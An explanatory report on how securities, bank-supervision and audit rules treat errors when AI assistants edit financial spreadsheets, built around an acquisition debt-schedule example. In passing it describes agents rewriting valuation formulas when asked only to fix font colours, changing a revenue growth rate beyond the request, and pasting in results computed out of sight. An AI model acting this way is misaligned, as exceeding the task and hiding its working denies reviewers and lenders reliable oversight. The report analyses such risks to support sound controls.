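### When a small error is material

Everything so far depends on which errors count as material. In the United States, the best-known guidance is *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors. The bulletin deals with a rule of thumb that a misstatement of less than 5% is immaterial. In its example, errors overstate a company's net income by 4%, and the managers and auditor accept this because no item is off by more than 5%.

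The staff disagree. They accept 5% as a starting point, but say that a percentage cannot replace a full analysis. An error is material if a reasonable person relying on the accounts would probably have judged differently without it. A small error can meet this test if, for example, it:

- turns a loss into a profit;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- increases managers' bonuses;
- makes a company appear to comply with the terms of a loan.

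The last of these applies to the acquisition model. The faulty interest formula overstates equity value by only 1.2%, well under 5%, but it can also hide a breach of the lender's minimum-cash requirement, so the error is material to the lender whatever its effect on the valuation.

The bulletin also tells companies to consider each misstatement separately and then all of them together. If revenue is materially overstated, an equal overstatement of costs does not correct the error, even though profit is right. Similarly, another mistake in the acquisition model could lower cash by $6 million and cancel the effect of the missing interest. Year-end cash would then be correct until someone changed an input, but the interest would still be wrong.

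The bulletin expresses the staff's views and is not a binding rule. It covers financial statements filed with the SEC, not a buyer's private model, though its reasoning applies to both. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts reviewing it after 25 years, including its architect, Lynn Turner, saw no need for a change.

The 5% rule of thumb concerns the size of an error. It is unrelated to 95% accuracy, which means that 95% of cells or decisions are right. The interest formula produces a different percentage on each measure.

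| Measure | Effect of the faulty interest formula |
|---|---|
| Changed cells that contain the faulty formula | 5% (12 of 240) |
| Equity value | 1.2% too high |
| Cash at year end | 30% too high |
| Interest in 2027 | 50% too low |

One wrong cell can do enormous damage, even though an accuracy score would count it as a single wrong input. In 1995, a tax accountant left out a minus sign when entering a $1.3 billion loss at Fidelity's Magellan fund, according to Thorne and Collins. The loss became a gain, which changed the fund's estimated payout by $2.6 billion. The fund had to tell shareholders they would not receive a promised dividend.

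### Near-zero tolerance for client and reported figures

One position is that a firm should accept almost no residual error in figures that go to clients or into published accounts. The best argument for it is that the people who rely on these figures usually cannot check them, and the firm may be unable to undo the harm. The firm also cannot safely dismiss small errors, because they can be material. The break-even rule also supports this position. If an uncaught error would cost $6 million, a $400 review is worthwhile even when only one edit in 9,000 has a material error.

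Ordinary review cannot meet a standard that treats every error as unacceptable. To reduce a residual error rate of 18.2% to 0.1%, a firm would need six independent reviews, each catching 60% of the remaining errors. If the reviewers share the blind spot described above, no number of reviews would be enough. A firm that declares errors unacceptable may also stop measuring them, which leaves its staff little reason to report the ones they find.

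In its discussion of company records, the SEC bulletin says that "reasonableness" is not an absolute standard of exactitude, and that companies need not spend heavily to correct small misstatements. But it adds that leaving an error in place is unlikely to be reasonable when correcting it costs little. Near-zero tolerance is easier to defend as a limit on material errors than as a ban on all errors. Near-zero tolerance also requires a better draft or a different kind of check, since repeating the same review achieves little.

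### Parity with human work

Others would accept an AI edit if it is as reliable as a person's. The strongest argument for this view is that it holds assistants and analysts to the same standard. Panko reports that people make errors in roughly 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing, calculating and programming. A firm that demands perfection only from the assistant could reject it even if it makes fewer errors than the firm's analysts.

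Matching human accuracy is a low standard, however, if the human work is poor, and few firms have measured their own error rates. At the rates found in laboratory studies, an analyst would get the acquisition edit wrong more often than not, and an assistant that only matched the analyst would do little to reassure a lender. The comparison also has to cover the errors left after review, not just those in the draft.

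Processes with the same average error rate can also carry different risks. Suppose a firm has 50 models, each with a 2% chance of containing a material error. If 50 analysts each edit one model independently, the firm can expect about one faulty model and will almost never have ten. If one assistant edits all 50 and its errors come from a single misunderstanding, there may be a 98% chance that every model is right and a 2% chance that every model is wrong. The expected number of faulty models is still one, but the firm now risks having all its valuations wrong at the same time.

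### Early use with correction of every output

A more permissive position is to start using an assistant while it still makes many mistakes and have people correct everything it produces. Arderne recommends this in *AI with Humans in the Loop*: "Deploy at 80%, let analysts correct 20%". He is a co-founder of Sea.dev, which sells AI for assessing loans to small and medium-sized businesses. He argues that lenders should ask how fast an AI can learn, not how accurate it is today.

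Arderne's best argument is that a firm learns nothing by waiting. If analysts review every output and record what they change, the firm finds out which tasks the assistant handles badly, and the developer can improve the instructions. Arderne says this approach cut the time each analyst spent copying borrowers' figures into a standard format from 35 hours a month to two, with people still reviewing every field. He also claims credit quality stayed the same, but his slides give no error rates from before or after the change.

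The weak point is the assumption that analysts will correct all of the 20%. If an assistant gets 80% of the decisions in the acquisition edit right, it makes four mistakes on average. A reviewer who finds 60% of them leaves an average of 1.6, and 81% of edits still contain at least one mistake. To cut that share to 5%, the reviewer would have to find and fix almost 99% of the mistakes, far above any average detection rate in the experiments.

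Arderne's own checklist limits the approach to tasks where senior staff could spot errors in minutes, the firm could track its correction rate, and the AI could act on the corrections. Copying figures from a borrower's accounts may qualify, because a reviewer can compare each field with a source document. An edit to a linked debt schedule is much harder to check that way. The firm could still use the assistant early on such edits, for example on a copy of the model while an analyst makes the real edit by hand. It would get the same record of mistakes without relying on the reviewer to catch them all.

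## What do bank supervisors require?

US bank supervisors have no binding rule specifically for AI edits to financial models. Their main guidance, revised on 17 April 2026, covers some of the workbooks an assistant might edit but not the assistant itself. Britain, Canada and Singapore also rely mostly on guidance, though theirs covers more kinds of AI. The European Union has a binding rule on human oversight, but few spreadsheet edits fall under it.

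### What counts as a model in the United States

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), usually called SR 26-2. The OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 replaces SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017.

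The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, which spreadsheets often contain, and rule-based software that does not use such theory. SR 11-7 was broader. Its definition did not include the word "complex", and it warned that spreadsheets and other user-built applications were particularly prone to model risk. SR 26-2 mentions spreadsheets only as an example of where simple arithmetic is used.

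A workbook can still be a model, because the exclusion depends on the calculation, not the software. Suppose a large US bank uses the acquisition workbook to decide whether to lend the buyer $400 million. The debt schedule multiplies a balance by an interest rate, which looks like simple arithmetic, but the valuation sheet applies financial theory to produce an estimate by discounting forecast cash flows. Since the debt schedule feeds the forecasts the bank relies on, it could reasonably treat the whole workbook as one model.

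### Materiality, validation and independent challenge

In SR 26-2, *materiality* means the importance of a model, not the size of an error in it. It depends on how much the output affects the bank's business decisions and what the bank uses the model for. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes that would make it more important. More material models warrant closer oversight, and a workbook that supports a $400 million loan would probably be one of them, even at a bank with hundreds of loans.

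Validation tests whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. Validators examine the model's design and construction, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it while the bank uses it. Only examining the construction could catch the faulty interest formula before the bank lends. Comparing forecast and actual cash might eventually reveal the $6 million gap, but only after the bank has made the loan.

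Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, the agencies accept use before validation, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations, informs the people affected and considers controls such as limits on its use. The agencies are less specific about later changes. The timing of validation depends partly on how often a model changes and by how much. A deal team that changes the closing date in its model a week before signing therefore has to decide whether the edit needs a new validation.

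The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who have relevant knowledge, enough independence, and enough standing to get changes made. The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about which part of the organisation the reviewers belong to. A bank therefore doesn't need a separate department for every check, but the analyst who instructed the assistant would struggle to meet the independence condition. Internal audit generally tests whether this process works rather than repeating the validation.

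The agencies also recommend that banks assess the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods, along with anything else that could affect several models at once. They did not write this recommendation for AI assistants, but it suits them well because a mistake that an assistant repeats across workbooks would affect several models.

### What the guidance can and cannot compel

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to smaller banks whose models are unusually complex or widespread, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking.

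SR 26-2 is guidance, even for the largest banks. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, for example by skipping one recommended validation. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. For instance, examiners could object to a bank's lending practice if it repeatedly made large loans based on models that nobody had checked.

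### When an excluded assistant edits an included model

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces new content such as text or formulas, and agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An assistant that edits a workbook usually does both. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance.

The agencies do not discuss what happens when an excluded tool edits an included model. But their definition of a model depends on what it does, not on who wrote its formulas. The most natural reading is that a valuation workbook that was in scope before an AI edit stays in scope afterwards. The lender would then apply the guidance to the edited workbook and its own policies to the assistant.

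| Question | Answer in SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Does the guidance cover the assistant? | No |
| Does an AI edit take a workbook out of scope? | Nothing in the definition suggests that it does |
| Is the acquisition workbook a model? | The bank decides, based on its complexity and use of theory |
| Does the edit require a new validation? | No fixed rule; the extent of the change and the workbook's importance both matter |
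| Must a person approve every AI edit? | Not addressed |
| How accurate must the assistant be? | Not addressed |

Under this division, a conventional statistical model that predicts late payments is in scope, but an assistant that can rewrite the formulas behind a much larger lending decision is not. A bank that looked only at its list of models might examine the statistical model closely and never test the assistant.

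### Why the agencies left AI out, and what critics say

The agencies' stated reason is that generative and agentic AI are novel and changing rapidly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the resulting gap, arguing that bankers now have to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agentic AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies.

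Others see less of a retreat. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June opinion article in American Banker, suggests that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools for checking whether banks' AI systems operate safely.

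The agencies have a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests, which a new AI system could make obsolete within months. That reason is less convincing for the broad principles of independent challenge, clear responsibilities and adequate records, which would be useful whatever the technology and which SR 26-2 already lets banks adapt. The OCC has since moved some way towards this view, indicating in November that certain model-risk principles may be instructive for generative and agentic AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

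### The promised request for information

In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on model risk management, including banks' use of AI and specifically generative and agentic systems. Such a request is a formal call for comments and imposes no rules. It was still planned on 12 June, according to a Reuters report on CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

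The agencies do not appear to have issued the broader request on model risk by the end of November 2026, so its questions remain unknown. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reviews related measures up to mid-November, including a September framework for state bank examiners, and does not mention the request. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC refers to agentic AI in that request and asks how examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption. The FDIC's request does not replace the broader one on model risk.

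By October, without waiting for the comments, examiners at the three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and whether they can audit the agents' decisions, according to unnamed sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank whose staff use an assistant on lending models may therefore have to explain its controls, even though no rule specifies them.

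### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework that examiners may use to assess banks' AI. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI and its potential, not a claim that the systems outperform people. The framework covers OCC-supervised banks, mainly national banks and federal savings associations.

The OCC's supervisory framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks will probably read the framework closely anyway, because it shows what an examiner might ask.

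The central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). An Excel assistant can draft a practice model and later alter the workbook behind a loan without any change in its software. Mayer Brown notes that a use the bank approved for internal research may need further review once it affects decisions.

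The OCC distinguishes two forms of human oversight. A *human in the loop* reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, like an analyst who checks the 240 changed cells before the lender relies on them. A *human on the loop* monitors the system as it works and can intervene, as an employee might by watching for alerts while an agent updates dozens of workbooks overnight.

Neither arrangement helps if the reviewer cannot do the job properly. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. A reviewer who had to approve 40 edits like the acquisition edit in an eight-hour day would have 12 minutes for each, including time to consult the loan agreement. National Law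 Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* warns that clicking an approval button may not amount to meaningful oversight.

An examiner may also object to an edit that produced the right numbers, because under the framework, activity outside an approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, the valuation formulas that the agent rewrote when asked to correct font colours would be a problem for the bank even if they all worked.

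The OCC's framework has four illustrative risk tiers, based on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how independently the system acts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the critical tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next one down. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the lowest tier is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data.

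The lender's edit would probably fall in the second-highest tier because it involves confidential figures and supports an underwriting decision. That classification means the bank should take more care, but the OCC attaches no fixed controls to the tiers, such as a required number of reviewers or a limit on residual error.

A single test before launch may not be enough for AI assistants, because they can give different answers to the same request and a vendor can change the underlying AI model after the bank has tested it. Banks should also keep records that let them reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. For a workbook, a change log would supply much of that record.

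Most assistants come from outside vendors, so the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties is also relevant. The agencies have proposed replacing it because banks often applied it too broadly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* says the new version would let a bank accept some residual risk where reducing it is impractical. This applies to vendor relationships, not errors in a particular model, but it shows that supervisors do not always expect banks to remove every risk. The proposal is not final, and the agencies extended the comment period on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

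### Britain, Canada and Singapore

American supervisors separate generative AI from other models. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) instead start from broad definitions of a model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has proposed guidelines specifically for AI.

| Text | Legal status | Dates | Coverage of AI |
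|---|---|---|---|
| UK: PRA SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | In effect since 17 May 2024 | No exclusion for generative AI |
| Canada: OSFI Guideline E-23 | Guidance | Published September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 | Definition of a model includes AI methods |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines on AI risk | Proposed guidance | Consultation from November 2025 to 31 January 2026; 12-month transition proposed | Includes generative AI and agents |
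| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law | Applies to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems only |

SS1/23 applies to British banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. An assistant that turns a written request into formulas could therefore count as a model in Britain, although US supervisors exclude it.

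The PRA also expects firms to consider suitable model controls for rule-based methods that fall outside its definition of a model but are complex and materially affect decisions. These could include an elaborate debt schedule that a US bank might treat as simple arithmetic. Spreadsheets are not automatically exempt, and firms should test the systems that run their models and control changes to them.

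The PRA expects a senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk, independent validators to challenge how staff develop and use models, and firms to have a process for approving model changes. It does not ask for a person to approve every changed formula.

E-23 will cover a wider group of firms, including insurers. Until it takes effect, the 2017 version applies to deposit-taking institutions. The new definition of a model does not depend on the software, so a user-built spreadsheet can qualify if it applies assumptions or statistical techniques to data. OSFI expects controls throughout a model's life, including when staff modify it, and it separates model development from model review. It lists a model's autonomy among the factors that can raise its risk rating, so an assistant that edits workbooks unattended could warrant closer review than one that only suggests a formula.

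MAS proposes that financial institutions assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then match human oversight, testing and change management to the risk. An assistant in Excel would be covered because it is AI, whether or not the workbook is a model. This avoids the awkward American case but doesn't settle how to check the workbook. The proposed guidelines focus on AI systems, not on spreadsheets that staff build without them.

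### When the EU's oversight rule applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the other texts in the table. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

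The most relevant use for lenders on the Act's high-risk list is assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not include corporate valuation, cash forecasting or routine reporting. The acquisition edit falls outside the oversight rule because the borrower is a company, however large the loan. A sole trader is harder to classify because the borrower is also an individual.

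Most spreadsheet assistants are general tools that their vendors do not sell for credit scoring. But a bank that adapts one to assess mortgage applicants may become the system's provider under the Act and take on the design duties as well as the user's duties. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, such as putting documents into a standard format. The exemption does not apply when the system profiles individuals, which a tool that evaluates applicants from their personal data would normally do.

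It is less clear whether an assistant that edits a credit-scoring workbook is high-risk. It does not assess anyone if it only corrects the formatting, but if it chooses the weights that decide which applicants get a loan, the bank would have a weaker case for treating the edit as outside the high-risk category. The finished workbook might not be an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and fixed formulas do not.

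The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

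## What do financial-reporting, securities and audit rules require?

American law holds a company's executives responsible for its reported figures, whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the formulas behind them. The main binding rules for companies, auditors and broker-dealers do not mention AI, and the documents that do are guidance. In an audit, a reviewer's signature is weak evidence of a review unless there is also evidence of what the reviewer checked.

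### Sections 302 and 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it.

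Section 404 requires management to assess the company's *internal control over financial reporting* every year. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also attest to that assessment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these auditors, and its *AS 2201* covers audits of internal control. That standard defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that gives reasonable assurance that a company's published accounts are reliable. Internal control cannot guarantee this, because people make mistakes and managers can override controls.

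Suppose the buyer in the acquisition model is a listed American company. Before the deal closes, the company uses the workbook to help set a price, and these rules have little bearing on the workbook. After closing, the company's accountants use the debt schedule to record interest. The faulty formula returns zero for the third quarter, so the quarterly report leaves out $8 million of interest. The two executives could certify that report without opening the workbook.

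The company can fail its internal-control assessment even if the assistant makes no mistake. A company cannot describe its internal control as effective if it has a *material weakness*, which is a gap in control that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. The severity of a gap depends on the misstatements it could allow, whether or not any have occurred. If the assistant wrote the interest formula correctly but nobody competent checked it, the reported interest would be right, but the company might still have a material weakness.

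For the same reason, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts cannot conclude that the company's review works, and has to test the review directly. The company cannot rely on the auditor to catch its mistakes, because the auditor's work is not part of the company's controls.

### What this means for a spreadsheet

Neither section lists spreadsheet controls, but if an error in a formula could materially misstate a reported figure, the company needs a control that would prevent or catch it. For the debt schedule, that would normally involve four things.

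| Control | In the debt schedule | What an AI assistant complicates |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only named staff can change the approved version | The assistant may work through the analyst's account, so the change log may not show which of them made a change |
| Change approval | Someone authorises the new formulas before the accountants use them | One request can change 240 cells, including some that nobody meant to change |
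| Review | A competent person checks the interest against the loan agreement | The assistant's summary of its own work is not independent evidence |
| Retained evidence | The company keeps both versions, the change log and the reviewer's notes | Repeating the request later may produce a different edit |

A small finance team may not have enough people to separate these jobs. The PCAOB's standard allows smaller companies to use alternative controls if they are effective. For example, a chief financial officer who recalculates the interest each quarter might make up for an analyst who both edits and approves the workbook. The recalculation would have to be precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

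Auditors generally consider an automated control less risky than a manual one if the company controls access and changes to its software. That makes sense for a fixed check that the balance sheet balances, but not for an AI assistant, whose answers can vary.

### What a reviewer has to show

Many companies rely on management reviews, in which a manager compares recorded amounts with expected ones and investigates large differences. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns auditors that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that such a review works. The alert is staff guidance on how to apply the binding standard, not a rule itself.

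According to the alert, the auditor should find out who did the review, whether that person had the necessary competence and authority, and what information they used. The auditor also looks at how often the review takes place, how large a difference has to be before the reviewer investigates it, and how the reviewer resolves it.

These details determine whether a review could have caught the missing interest. Suppose a finance director signs the review form after comparing total quarterly costs of $300 million with the budget and investigating differences above $10 million. The missing $8 million would not prompt an investigation. A controller who signs the same form after checking each loan separately would expect interest of 2% on $400 million, or $8 million, and would see at once that zero is wrong.

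The expected figure also has to come from outside the workbook, either from the loan agreement or from a statement from the lender. If the budget came from the faulty workbook, it too would show zero interest for the third quarter, and the controller would find no difference, however precise the comparison.

A useful record of the controller's review would include the relevant loan terms, the calculation, the difference, and the corrected formula, so that an auditor could do more than ask whether the review took place. The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, these are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the check. Asking alone is not enough to show that a control works. A control can sometimes fail and still count as effective, because the standard calls for only reasonable assurance.

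Auditors have often tested these reviews badly. In 2010, PCAOB inspectors looked at 309 audits by eight firms and found that in 46, or 15%, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. In 39 of those, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The 2013 alert lists inadequate testing of management reviews as a common failing.

There were fewer serious findings in the preliminary results for 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the AICPA Conference* (2025). Even so, a clean audit opinion is weak evidence that somebody checked a particular spreadsheet properly.

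### COSO's test of reliance on AI

Management and the auditor must use the same recognised framework to assess internal control. Most American companies use one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. In February, COSO added advice on AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). The advice is voluntary, but auditors who already use COSO's framework are likely to take it seriously.

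COSO asks whether the company *relies* on AI, meaning that management uses AI output as part of its evidence that a control works. In its example, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents. The company relies on AI if a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's matches, but not if an employee repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample of them and documents the result.

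A company that relies on AI should keep a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version. It should also be able to explain how it chose any sample and how it handled exceptions. If it does not rely on AI, lighter records may be enough.

The distinction is useful but does not fully cover an assistant that edits a workbook. In the acquisition model, the AI produces the formula that the control has to check, not the evidence that the check worked. If the controller recalculates the interest from the loan agreement, the company may not be relying on AI in COSO's sense, even though AI wrote the formula. The company still has to control the change to the workbook. If the controller instead accepts the assistant's statement that it verified the schedule, the company is relying on AI.

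Other parts of COSO's advice apply in both cases. Staff should treat AI output as a claim that needs support, and human checking should increase with the risk. The person who configures the AI should not also approve its output. COSO calls for records that show what someone evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, but without so much paperwork that it cancels the benefit of using AI.

One of COSO's examples involves an error much like the missing interest. An AI process records expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stops recording the monthly cost. The accountants notice when they compare the month's figures with what they expected, but the correction delays their work and contributes to an adjustment the next month. Afterwards, the controller reviews the logic of the automatic entries at every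 month end.

Two of COSO's suggestions deserve more caution. One is to compare the outputs of independent AI models, but these models often make the same errors. The other is to define control failure by tolerances on several measures, such as accuracy and bias, instead of a simple pass or fail. An assistant could leave out $8 million of interest and stay within a 1% error tolerance, so the auditor would still have to ask whether a material misstatement could go undetected.

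### What regulators have said about AI

The SEC's approach is similar to COSO's. In a statement reported on 4 December, the SEC's chief accountant's office said that existing laws and control frameworks still apply when companies use AI. Management remains responsible for the accounts and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor, according to Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish news report. The office finds that companies mainly use AI for tasks such as accounting research and document review, although some have begun using it to close and consolidate their accounts.

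The PCAOB has been slower to give specific advice. CalCPA, the professional body for accountants in California, notes that the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not cover AI specifically. The PCAOB speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* refers to reports that some companies plan to have AI write the first draft of their financial statements, and suggests that a "human-in-the-lead" may be more appropriate than a "human-in-the-loop". The phrase implies that a person should direct the work as well as check it, but it does not give auditors a test they could apply.

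Audit firms largely believe that existing standards do not prevent them from using AI, according to CalCPA. But in November 2025 Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, said the board had fallen behind on AI and that firms needed clear principles for validating it and documenting its use (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). By May 2026, commenters had asked the board in dozens of letters to make AI a high priority (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

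Existing standards are clear enough about reviewing a spreadsheet, because the reviewer's duties do not depend on who wrote its formulas. Ho's argument is stronger when an auditor uses AI to test the spreadsheet and must decide how much evidence the AI's answer provides.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) describes its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance is for audit firms, so it applies to an auditor's own AI tools and not to an assistant that a company uses to prepare its accounts.

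The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the safeguards into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms use professional judgement to decide how much to do in each group. An audit firm could therefore justify less human review of a well-tested tool, but it would have to explain why it had enough confidence in the output. According to Morgan-Harrold, the FRC had already issued guidance in June 2025 on what it expects firms to document.

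International standard-setters are also starting with guidance. In November, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published the first of four guides on AI tools. The guide adds no new requirements. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) says the guide on using and overseeing these tools during an audit will follow in 2027.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Legal status | Names AI? |
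|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 404 | Listed companies and their auditors | Law | No |
| AS 2201 | Auditors | Binding standard | No |
| COSO's advice | Companies and auditors | Voluntary | Yes |
| SEC staff statement | Companies | Staff view | Yes |
| FRC guidance | Audit firms | Guidance | Yes |
| IAASB guide | Audit firms | Guidance | Yes |

### Why a person still signs off on loan losses

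Loan-loss estimates show how these duties work in practice. American accounting rules require a bank to set aside an allowance for the losses it expects on its loans, and a higher allowance lowers the bank's profit. Accounting advisers interviewed in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) said that banks use AI for routine work but do not let it decide the size of the allowance.

Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told Lugo that AI typically updates credit scores and property values or matches terms across loan documents. A bank could also let it estimate the allowance, but the bank would then have to explain to regulators and auditors which factors the AI considered, how they affected the estimate, and why the result differs from one loan to another. Human sign-off adds little if the person signing can't explain these things.

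An AI tool that is asked only to help with a loan-loss estimate can end up determining it. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of property loans and expects borrowers who owe 2% of that, or $20 million, to default. If it expects to recover 60% of the $20 million by selling the properties, it needs an allowance of $8 million. If an AI tool then updates the property values and the expected recovery rises to 70%, the allowance falls to $6 million and pre-tax profit rises by $2 million. Whoever signs off on the allowance therefore has to check the property values as well as the final figure.

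An assistant that writes Excel formulas is easier to examine than a system that only returns an answer, because a reviewer can follow each formula without knowing why the assistant chose it. The reviewer can't do this if the assistant does the calculation elsewhere and pastes in the result, as some agents did in the benchmark tests.

Nachand expects that regulators would not fully trust AI estimates until banks had run them alongside their existing methods for a long period. For example, the old method might give $8 million and the AI $6 million. The bank would trace the difference to the property values and could have someone check a sample of them before the new figure affected its accounts. Running both methods for several quarters also shows whether the AI's results drift as it takes in new information.

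Parallel running can show that two estimates differ, but not which one is right, and actual losses may take years to appear. A test during steady growth also gives little evidence of how the AI would perform in a recession. If both methods use the same wrong property values, comparing their results will not reveal the error.

Nachand, an adviser, has not seen a bank correct its financial statements because of bad data from an AI model that estimated loan losses. This is one person's experience, and such errors would be rare anyway if few banks let AI make the estimate. Outside banking, Morgan-Harrold mentions a company where poorly checked output from a language model contributed to inaccurate published data and influenced how ratings agencies assessed the company. He does not name it, so the account is hard to verify.

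Caution about AI may also be fading in finance outside banks. NewsBreak's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* reports a survey by the accounting firm BDO, which found that AI has moved into the estimates and judgements that external auditors review, and that confidence in it is growing faster than the evidence to support its results. BDO has an interest in the subject because it sells audits, but the finding fits the SEC's observation that some companies now use AI to close their books.

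### Supervision at broker-dealers

An investment bank that advises the buyer has different duties. In the United States, the part of the bank that handles securities and deals is usually a broker-dealer regulated by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA rules. The firm must have written procedures and assign qualified supervisors, whom FINRA calls registered principals, to its different types of business.

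Rule 3110 covers staff's work in general, including what they do with an AI assistant, although it does not mention AI. In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. The notice creates no new duties. If a firm uses AI to supervise employees, for example by reviewing their emails, its procedures should address the model's accuracy and reliability.

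FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, discusses AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their authority or are hard to audit (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*). An assistant that changes the revenue growth rate when an analyst asks only for a new closing date has exceeded its authority in this sense.

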